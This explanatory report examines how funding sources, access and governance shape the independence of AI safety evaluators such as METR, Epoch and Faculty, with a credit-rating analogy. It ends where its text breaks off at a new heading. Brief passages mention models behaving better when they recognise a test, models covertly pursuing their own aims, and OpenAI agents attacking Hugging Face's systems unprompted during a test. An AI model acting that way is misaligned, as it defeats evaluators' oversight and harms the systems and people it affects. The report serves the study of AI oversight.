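# The independence of AI safety evaluators when their funding or governance changes

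## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to be independent?

AI safety evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or inspect its safety practices, and report what they find. Some of their tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or give useful advice on making a pathogen. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying to users or taking actions nobody asked for. An evaluator is independent to the extent that it can reach and publish an unfavourable conclusion with little harm to itself, and that nobody who dislikes the conclusion can block it. Most evaluators lack full independence in some respect, because the models belong to the companies they examine.

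### What an evaluation produces, and for whom

Researchers usually put a series of questions or scenarios to a system and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The simplest result is a capability score, such as the share of hacking exercises the model completed. A risk finding is an interpretation of that score, such as the conclusion that the model would help an amateur past the hard parts of building a weapon. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. Other results reach the public mainly through the developer's "system card", the document that accompanies a new model, which can give little detail about how the testers got them.

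Developers are the first to use evaluation results. They test, fix and test again before they decide on a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the others who need a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist. An insurer needs data on a risk before covering it, and some insurers currently exclude harm from AI altogether. A government agency buying an AI system may have nobody on its staff who could test it. As evidence that outside testing helps, the paper cites pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems which developers then corrected. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three evaluators with an obvious interest in the growth of the field, but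 the corrected problems are still concrete examples.

An independent evaluator can still be wrong if its test is poor. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, and evaluators worry about models that recognise a test and behave better during it. Independence only removes the concern that someone with a stake in the result may have shaped it.

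### Who the evaluators are

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman gave NPR. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on outside checks of AI companies. The evaluators differ mostly in who pays them and who can give them orders.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded by donations. It accepts free use of developers' models but says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is a commercial evaluator. In September 2026 it partnered with Anthropic to test Anthropic's Claude models and their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and is funded by taxpayers.

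University groups often work with far fewer resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes SAfriSenti, a project of the universities of the Witwatersrand and Johannesburg that tested how well language models recognise sentiment in African languages. The team had no external funding. It used university hardware and rented cloud computing, and volunteers labelled the data.

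The smallest evaluators are projects run by one person, who sets the agenda, does or directs the testing, decides what to publish and controls the money. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of developers' safety practices that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, worked roughly this way.

### Independence of mind and independence on paper

Accountants distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind means that only the evidence affects an auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider who looked at her income, contracts and connections would find no good reason to doubt that judgement. An AI evaluator may keep an open mind even though her income comes from the company she tests, or be prejudiced despite having no ties to it. Outsiders cannot inspect her mind, but they can read her contracts, list of donors or publication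 policy if someone discloses them.

Structural independence is the kind of independence that others can check. An evaluator has it when its money, authority and access are arranged so that an unfavourable finding does it little harm and those with an interest in the finding cannot block it. A conflict of interest exists when one could reasonably expect a second interest to influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. For example, Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of AI tools in large firms, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in the two companies' press releases about the evaluation work. This relationship is a conflict of interest even if Faculty's testers report every fault they find, and it is not evidence that they would do otherwise.

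Shared workplaces and personal ties can also create such conflicts. METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that people on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that testers need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. A rule against all personal ties would leave very few people eligible to do the work.

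Developers have begun to write their own definitions. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), independence requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The financial requirement is easy to apply, but a strict reading of the operational one would exclude almost anyone who tests an unreleased model, since only the developer can supply it.

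### What to study, what to publish, what to sell

A conflict of interest affects an evaluation, if at all, through the evaluator's choices. Limited time with a model can force an evaluator to drop questions even when no one has forbidden them. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with a model called Astra before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment, and in the end it received four days. AEF-1, a 2025 standard of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Short timelines are common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

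Deciding what to publish includes deciding how a report is worded, as well as whether it appears. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The agreement was unpaid, so any influence Anthropic had over the wording did not come from a fee. METR also said in the summary that it had not assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour follows the goals and limits its makers intended, so readers can at least see that the conclusions do not cover alignment.

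An evaluator that also sells products has customers whose goodwill it may want, and some of its findings may help or hurt sales. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced work inside OpenAI on a website that also invites visitors to try Apollo's product Watcher. Nonprofits do this too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shares a site with Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and with Transluce's published policy on independence.

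### Dependence on access

METR turns down developers' money, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

That power has several sources. The developer decides who sees a model before release, in which version and for how long. It decides whether testers may look at the model's internal workings or only type questions and read the answers. It often supplies the computing through credits, which are free allowances of model use or processor time that expire and may not be renewed. It also holds confidential information that a tester may need. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in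 AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who called this a sticking point, because what a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to judging a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who carries out the reviews.

Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation by three conditions, all of which they consider necessary. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret their results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must have the practical means to run and repeat tests. They must also have enough institutional continuity to keep assessing systems over time. An evaluator may meet only some of these conditions, as when a team is free to publish anything but relies on credits that end next month, or when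 a well-equipped laboratory works under a contract that restricts what it can publish.

Whether an evaluator meets the definition depends on two kinds of power over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which measures to use, and how to score and write up the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access used to run the tests. An evaluator has infrastructure authority if it controls these resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. A philanthropic grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own resource, while credits from a provider give only partial control.

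Adan and colleagues applied the scheme to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In one, a benchmark called Uhura, an African research community designed the tests and ran them on OpenAI and Anthropic models with free credits from OpenAI. Uhura received a partial rating for independence. Only two projects received a high rating: SAfriSenti, and a speech-recognition study by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, which paid for its computing with a Hewlett Foundation grant. Both had design and infrastructure authority, and no project with design authority alone was rated above partial.

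Poverty does not fully explain the pattern. The same paper examines three joint testing exercises by the international network of government AI safety institutes and finds no documented record of two members, Kenya and Canada, running a model in any of them.

This evidence has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The paper counts the ability to run tests as part of independence, so the link between independence and infrastructure authority is partly true by definition. The twelve cases, drawn from public documents, cannot support statistical conclusions, and some roles may have existed without being documented. The paper also seems to understate the influence that grants give funders. A foundation cannot shut off a grantee's computers during a study, but it can decline to renew the grant, and all twelve projects relied on time-limited resources.

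### Evaluation, audit and research collaboration

METR's early work with developers shows that a real test can fall far short of this definition even when outsiders take it for oversight. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The testers saw several versions of the model but not the final one. They could not fine-tune it. Fine-tuning trains a model further on particular tasks and can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning misses. Under their nondisclosure agreement, the testers had no right or duty to tell outsiders what they found, and OpenAI was not formally expected to consider the results when deciding on release.

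METR has said that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, although some observers had come to think of it as an auditor of the big developers. It described its work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said that the work provided no meaningful oversight. Its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation for others to use.

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity, however thorough or slight, that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination that a qualified party uses to assure others that stated information is accurate or that a company is meeting the relevant standards. Research collaborators give no such assurance, because they work with the developer on a shared question, so a reader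 who mistakes a collaboration for an audit will credit the developer with a check that nobody performed. Apollo Research was a collaborator in this sense when it joined OpenAI in stress-testing a form of training intended to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of their own.

METR's role has since grown. Anthropic says that in the year to October 2026, METR carried out several reviews of the company's Risk Reports, which are its own assessments of the dangers its models pose.

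### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test and without being told to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. In the same essay, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded third-party evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

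Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also dates the pledge to 12 September.

An embedded evaluator would have access that the GPT-4 testers lacked. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, describes evaluators who work inside the developer, observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to employees. They would also depend on the developer for nearly everything they saw. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, and the September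 pledges were voluntary. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there was no settled system for funding their work.

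## How does each source of money influence an evaluator's decisions?

Evaluators receive money or substitutes for it in nine main ways, and most combine several. In each case, someone can cut off the support, and their interests help determine whether the pressure affects what the evaluator studies, publishes or sells. Every source leaves some conflict of interest, so an evaluator that switches sources replaces one kind of dependence with another.

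| Source | Who can withdraw it | Decision it mainly affects | Conflict it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's savings | Only the operator, until the money runs out | What to study, because the budget is small | The need to please a funder or client |
| Philanthropic grants | The foundation, usually at renewal | What to study | The need to sell anything to developers |
| Individual donations | Each donor | What to study, and also what to publish if donors work for a developer or own its shares | Reliance on one large funder, if there are many donors |
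| Government budgets | Ministers and legislators | What to study and what to publish | Reliance on developers' money |
| Free model access and credits | The developer | What to study and what to publish | None, though they reduce the cash an evaluator must raise |
| Fees from developers | The developer | What to publish | Reliance on donors' priorities |
| Fees from users of the results | The customers | What to study, and whether the public sees the results | Reliance on the developer under test |
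| Product sales | The customers | What to sell, and also what to publish if developers are customers | Reliance on grants |
| Equity investment | Investors, who can refuse the next round | What to sell | Immediate reliance on any one client |

### Savings and grants

An evaluator who lives on her savings has no funder or client to please. If she has saved $60,000 and spends $5,000 a month, she can test and publish for a year, whatever developers or foundations think of her results. Her small budget limits what she can study, since she cannot afford laboratory experiments or thousands of long runs on an expensive model. She may also still have a conflict of interest, such as owning shares in a developer or hoping to work for one. As her money runs out, she has more reason to think about her next job.

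A foundation loses no sales when a model fails a safety test, so a grant removes the commercial reason to soften a finding. The foundation mostly influences what an evaluator studies, because it chooses which proposals to pay for and can decline to renew a grant. Grant income can be very uneven. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests developers' safety methods, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. Charities sometimes record a multi-year grant in the year it is promised, so the drop in revenue does not prove that a funder withdrew. At the 2024 rate of spending, the remaining assets would last a little over two years, which gives an evaluator time to look for another funder after publishing something its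 current one dislikes.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small to support a large, lasting field of evaluators. Grantmakers also work under time pressure. Mowshowitz has recommended grants three times for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports several evaluators. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he wrote that even though he worked well beyond the required hours, he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on heuristics. Evaluators who know this have a reason to choose questions that grantmakers will immediately recognise as important.

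### Gifts from developers' staff and shareholders

Many small donors have little control over an evaluator because each can withdraw only a small sum, while one very large donor has about as much control as a foundation. The influence of donors who work for a developer is harder to judge. An engineer may want outsiders to test her employer's models harshly, but she may also hold shares that would lose value after a bad report. Her employer cannot withdraw her gift, but if many of an evaluator's donors work at one company, the evaluator's income will rise and fall with their pay and the company's share price.

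METR used to be open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes, who founded METR, described this policy in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* and listed it as an example of a conflicting incentive. The limit was loose. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026), and in a year like that the rule would have allowed almost $6.8 million from developers' staff.

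METR no longer accepts donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its *Why donate?*. The phrase "at the direction of" matters because many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, in which a charity holds the money and makes grants on the donor's recommendation. The payment may therefore arrive in the charity's name. The ban still seems to allow employees' money to reach METR indirectly, through pooled funds. Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, two of METR's supporters, combine gifts from many people, and an employee who gives to such a fund does not necessarily direct its later grant to METR.

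The published sentence also covers only employees, and does not mention former employees who kept their shares or outside investors. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped to fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and that these in turn supported METR. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares did not literally go to that organisation. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others".

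The chain of payments Bass described therefore remains unproven, but the kind of conflict he had in mind is real. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. A foundation with a holding like that would have less to give away if a damaging report lowered the share price. That would give any evaluator of Anthropic it funded a conflict of interest, even if nobody at the foundation gained personally.

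### Government budgets and free access

Government money removes the need to please developers or donors. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list independence, information security and access to classified material as advantages of evaluations that government institutes develop themselves. The drawbacks are that this approach is expensive and doesn't help evaluators outside government. They want publicly accountable bodies to play a larger part in developing evaluations for a serious risk when developers and outside evaluators both have other incentives.

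Ministers and legislators who fund evaluators have their own interests. CNBC reported that President Trump is unwilling to impede the growth of an industry that drives the American economy and stock market. An agency under leaders with that view may hesitate to study subjects or publish findings that would embarrass a large domestic company. A change of government can also end a programme that produced good results. Outside contracts spread this risk a little; METR, for example, earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office.

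Developers give evaluators free access and credits instead of cash, and can withdraw them. Barnes's other example of a conflicting incentive was the access that developers give METR for particular evaluations and that several also give it continuously for research. METR describes its free tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge for use of their models, as "significant" but gives no figure. An evaluator can publish an estimate of the value, as the research nonprofit MATS does. Its *Financial Transparency* page values the free ChatGPT Pro and Codex access it received from OpenAI in March 2026 at $120,000. The same page lists cash gifts of $11.8 million and $3.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The free access was small next to these donations, but $120,000 could be most of the budget of an evaluator without them.

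The cash value of a developer's support understates how much an evaluator depends on it. An evaluator that loses credits for a released model can usually pay the ordinary price, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model or to a developer's internal records and staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. No donation could replace this access if Anthropic withdrew it.

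### Fees, products and investors

A developer that pays for an evaluation controls both access to its model and the next contract. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on continuous demand from the companies they assess could have a reason to assess them favourably. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position must ask after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman of Fathom fears that evaluators without government oversight would "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Freedman has a stake in the argument because Fathom helped draft a bill for government-licensed evaluators, but the academics reason the same way.

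There is still a decent case for fees. AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models, so it seems fair for them to bear most of the cost of testing them. Thurnherr and colleagues also make this point, but they distinguish paying for the tests from performing them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) holds that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work, as part of a field modelled on larger, established industries. Fees also grow with the demand for testing, whereas grants grow only if a donor agrees. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, but has said that evaluation funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

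People who use the results can pay instead. One example is Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI and runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. According to its *Our funding*, its partners have included the hedge fund Bridgewater, the investment firm Sequoia, an electricity research institute and the British government. An investor normally wants an accurate assessment of a model, because an inaccurate one would lose it money. It may also want the results before anyone else, and it may care more about the model's commercial value than its dangers. Fees from users therefore reduce the pressure to flatter a developer, but increase the pressure to keep results private or focus on commercial value.

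Epoch has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before it accepts a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable and whether the results will be public, though it makes exceptions, for instance for governments with sensitive questions. It aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant so that donors do not subsidise a company's research. Whichever client it works for, Epoch has a financial interest in the industry because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more capacity when its work matters most. However, the shares would lose value if a finding, by Epoch or anyone else, reduced confidence in the whole industry.

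Product sales put pressure on an evaluator's decisions about what to sell and to whom. If developers are among the buyers, a sales team may worry about reports that the research team publishes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats both selling services to a model's maker and being paid by it as possible conflicts. The paper is a simulation with no data on how real evaluators behave, so it supports only the description of the incentive. Equity investors fund an evaluator before it has enough customers, and they expect growth in return. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Investors cannot normally demand their money back after a harsh report, but they can refuse to invest more. Their return may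 also depend on customers whom the report offends.

### What an unfavourable report costs

A rough formula gives the size of the pressure from one paying client:

expected revenue lost = annual budget × client's share × chance that the client leaves × years of business at stake

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has an annual budget of $2 million, and one developer pays 40% of it. If an unfavourable report creates a 25% chance of losing two years of that developer's business, the expected loss is $2 million × 40% × 25% × 2 = $400,000. The evaluator would actually lose either nothing or $1.6 million, and the average may understate how much a small organisation fears the larger loss.

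The 25% should include only the extra risk that the report creates. If the client already had a 10% chance of leaving and the report raised it to 25%, the report would account for 15 percentage points and an expected loss of $240,000. A contract that the client cannot end early would also lower the expected loss, as would having more clients. If the client paid 5% of the budget instead of 40%, a 25% chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of only $50,000.

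Now suppose the same evaluator is funded entirely by grants. It has no fees to lose, but the developer gives it $300,000 of credits a year and might withdraw them. With the same 25% chance and two years, the expected cost of replacing them is $300,000 × 25% × 2 = $150,000. Some foundations may also stop funding the evaluator if it can no longer see unreleased models. If $200,000 a year of its grants depended on that access, it would have a further expected loss of $200,000 × 25% × 2 = $100,000, for a total of $250,000. This is less than the fee-paid evaluator's expected loss. If half of the budget depended on access, however, this second loss would rise to $500,000 and the total to $650,000. Refusing fees therefore reduces the expected loss only if enough of the evaluator's donors would still support it after a developer ended its access.

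METR's record gives an idea of how much of an evaluator's work depends on access. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments of models and safety practices from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR marks 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The three without company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator with the same money and no cooperation from developers could still run tests like these or test other public models, but it could say little about what happens inside a company before a release.

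The formula leaves out reputation, which can push an evaluator toward harsher or softer reports. Other developers may avoid an evaluator known for harsh reports, but users and donors may prefer it, and they may abandon one caught softening a finding. The budget also leaves out future clients, although an evaluator that hopes to win a developer's business has a reason to please it before any contract exists. A researcher who might later apply for a job at the developer has something to lose from a hostile report, even when her employer does not.

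The chance of retaliation is the hardest figure to estimate, and a guess can easily exaggerate it. In its May 2026 review of a section of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey Anthropic had cited offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and other faults. METR also called it a "significant issue" that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR was using free tokens from Anthropic, which widened METR's access later that year. This is evidence that a developer may tolerate public criticism from an evaluator it supplies, but it is only one case, and a miscounted survey answer harms a developer far less than a finding that it should not release a model.

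### How METR pays for its work

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on a wide range of donors. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large institutional support came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, METR's joint project with the research organisation RAND, and about $17 million of that was for METR.

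Its income has since grown quickly. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. It said the money would pay for studies of autonomous capabilities and of AI systems that improve AI, tests of monitoring systems, risk assessments, and investigations of incidents. The entry in METR's list of updates does not name the donors, and METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so neither shows how much of the new money came from any one source.

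The $71 million is the amount pledged, so it is not directly comparable with the $13.6 million that METR received in 2024. The Audacious Project money alone exceeded the 2024 contributions, so at least part of it must belong to other years. Protos doubled the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, which assumes that the next six months would bring in as much as the previous six.

Money may no longer be METR's main constraint. In her earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that fundraising somewhat limited recruitment, because METR was competing for staff with companies whose pay was rising steeply. She later told Business Insider that the shortage was of talent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR then had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Large donations help it compete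 with developers for researchers and presumably made it easier to give up donations from developers' staff, but they don't reduce its dependence on access.

In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR undertakes to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any others in its reports on companies. According to Protos, METR states in the policy that it has never been paid for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". METR also says that it took no payment for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

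Confidentiality can limit what an evaluator discloses about its funding. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public information to information that only particular staff may see. The levels cover METR's funding and its relationships with developers, as well as details of unreleased models. Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, and a developer will not share a secret model with an evaluator that talks about it. But outsiders can check METR's conflicts of interest only as far as METR chooses to make the relevant facts public.

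### Who pays for the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, looks beyond METR to all the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards. For each evaluation, the paper identifies the organisation that performed it and that organisation's funders. The resulting network connects funders to evaluators and evaluators to models.

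The paper maps 519 evaluations, 68% of which are internal, meaning that developers tested their own models. The remaining 166 or so are external, roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and developers sometimes fund the organisations that help evaluate them. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders also repeatedly supports the outside evaluators. This funding is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

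Chance is a weak baseline here because foundations choose their subjects deliberately, and one with a programme on AI safety will naturally support several groups in that field. The result shows that a few sources recur, but not whether any of them influenced a finding. Counting evaluations also gives a brief set of questions the same weight as a month of testing.

The larger difficulty is that the data include only what developers, evaluators and funders chose to disclose. Developers decide which evaluations to cite, and an evaluation they don't cite isn't counted. METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen, for instance, would appear only if a developer had cited it in one of the 75 cards. Evaluators and funders decide how much to reveal about the money. Funding is more concentrated than the paper found if the missing donors are the same foundations again, and less concentrated if they are thousands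 of small donors. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends more transparency, a wider range of funders and stronger institutions to connect funders with evaluators.

### Philanthropists with a shared agenda

The main objection to philanthropic funding is that if a few foundations pay for most outside testing, their view of what is dangerous will determine what gets tested. Epoch AI, for example, depends heavily on one funder. It publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, almost all with amounts. Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million in itemised gifts since 2022, or about 96%, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total leaves out smaller donations and clients' fees, but Epoch would clearly have to shrink if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

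A funder in that position can influence an agenda without giving instructions, because the staff know what it cares about. Coefficient Giving has attached few formal conditions to its funding for Epoch. About $3.4 million, or 7% of its gifts, was for named purposes: computing, a public tracker of data centres and improvements to a mathematics benchmark. The rest was general support, which Epoch can spend on questions it chooses until it needs the next grant.

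Funders with similar worries may also leave the same subjects unfunded. Donors who fear that people will lose control of AI have good reason to pay METR, but less reason to pay for a project like SAfriSenti, which tested language models in African languages without external funding. The two projects need very different sums, so the contrast doesn't prove neglect, but it illustrates how a subject outside the largest donors' interests can depend on volunteers. Donors may also prefer certain results. A foundation that exists to reduce catastrophic risk might find alarming results more persuasive than reassuring ones, and an evaluator could respond to that when it applies to renew its grant.

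Defenders of foundation funding usually point out that foundations do not sell the models. A single unfavourable report can reduce a developer's revenue or force it to delay a product. A foundation without shares in the developer loses nothing from the same report, and may consider its money well spent if the report uncovers a danger. This is a strong argument for trusting a particular finding, although it is weaker where the foundation's wealth includes the developer's shares, and it does not answer the concern about neglected subjects.

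Outsiders can detect a missing evaluation more easily than a softened finding. Anyone can compare published evaluations with a list of risks and notice that nobody has tested for some of them, and another funder can then pay for the missing work. Readers usually can't tell from a report whether the evaluator softened a sentence to keep a client. Someone reading a single report therefore has less reason to worry about an ordinary foundation grant than about a fee paid by the developer. A government deciding whether it can rely on outside evaluators for all the risks it cares about has more reason to worry about the foundations, because the funders best placed to fill a gap may be the ones that left it.

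## Does changing who pays change the findings?

An evaluator with a reason to soften a report may not do so. To find out whether the payer affects the findings, researchers need to compare cases that differ in who pays and in as little else as possible. Some of the best evidence comes from credit rating, pollution auditing and drug research. In all three, findings tended to be more favourable when the party with the most to gain from them paid. The size of the difference varies a lot, and researchers disagree about how much of it is bias.

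### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is a letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Companies want high grades because they can then borrow at lower interest. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two main American agencies, used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies whose bonds they rate, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. This arrangement is called issuer-pays.

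*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap between the switches to estimate the effect of the new payer. It compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | Ratings of the same bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Moody's higher on average |
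| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No difference on average |

A simple comparison of S&P's ratings before and after 1974 would prove little, because the economy and the companies' finances changed too. Comparing the two agencies in a single year would also prove little, since one of them might always have been stricter. The paper instead looks at how the gap between the agencies changed:

effect = (S&P − Moody's, after the switch) − (S&P − Moody's, before the switch)

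A recession that made a bond riskier should lower both agencies' ratings, so subtracting one rating from the other removes its effect. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one then removes any lasting difference in strictness. The remaining difference reflects whatever changed at S&P in 1974 but not at Moody's. If both agencies had changed who pays on the same day, their ratings might have risen together, leaving the gap the same.

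Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a saving of $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Something else could have changed at S&P in the same year, such as its staff or methods. The paper's results partly address this, because ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had lower credit quality, and generally looser standards would presumably have raised other ratings too. The evidence still covers only one switch by one agency, and the sample begins too late to show what happened when Moody's changed who paid for its ratings.

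### More favourable or more accurate?

Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and finds that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. The suggested reason is that companies share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. If so, S&P was too pessimistic before 1974 because it had less information. More optimistic issuer-paid ratings also predicted higher profits later, which is hard to explain if the agencies were only flattering their clients.

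Both papers conclude that changing who paid changed the ratings, and both explanations fit the pattern of the increases. S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuers that paid the most, but weak companies may also have had more to explain in private.

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare default rates. If an agency rates its long-standing clients highly because it has favorable information about them, those clients should default less often than other firms. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer agency relationships had better ratings than similar firms but did not default less. The ratings benefit was larger for firms with more reason to pressure the agency or to manipulate what they told it. These relationships were not randomly assigned, but better information alone does not easily explain the result.

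Investors who pay for ratings also have an interest in the results. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators often let investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so some investors want risky, high-yielding bonds to have high ratings.

The think tank PPI has argued that issuer-pays ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This suggests that the agencies ranked the securities in the right order, but it doesn't show that the grades were accurate, because grades that were all two steps too generous would produce the same order.

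### The Gujarat pollution audits

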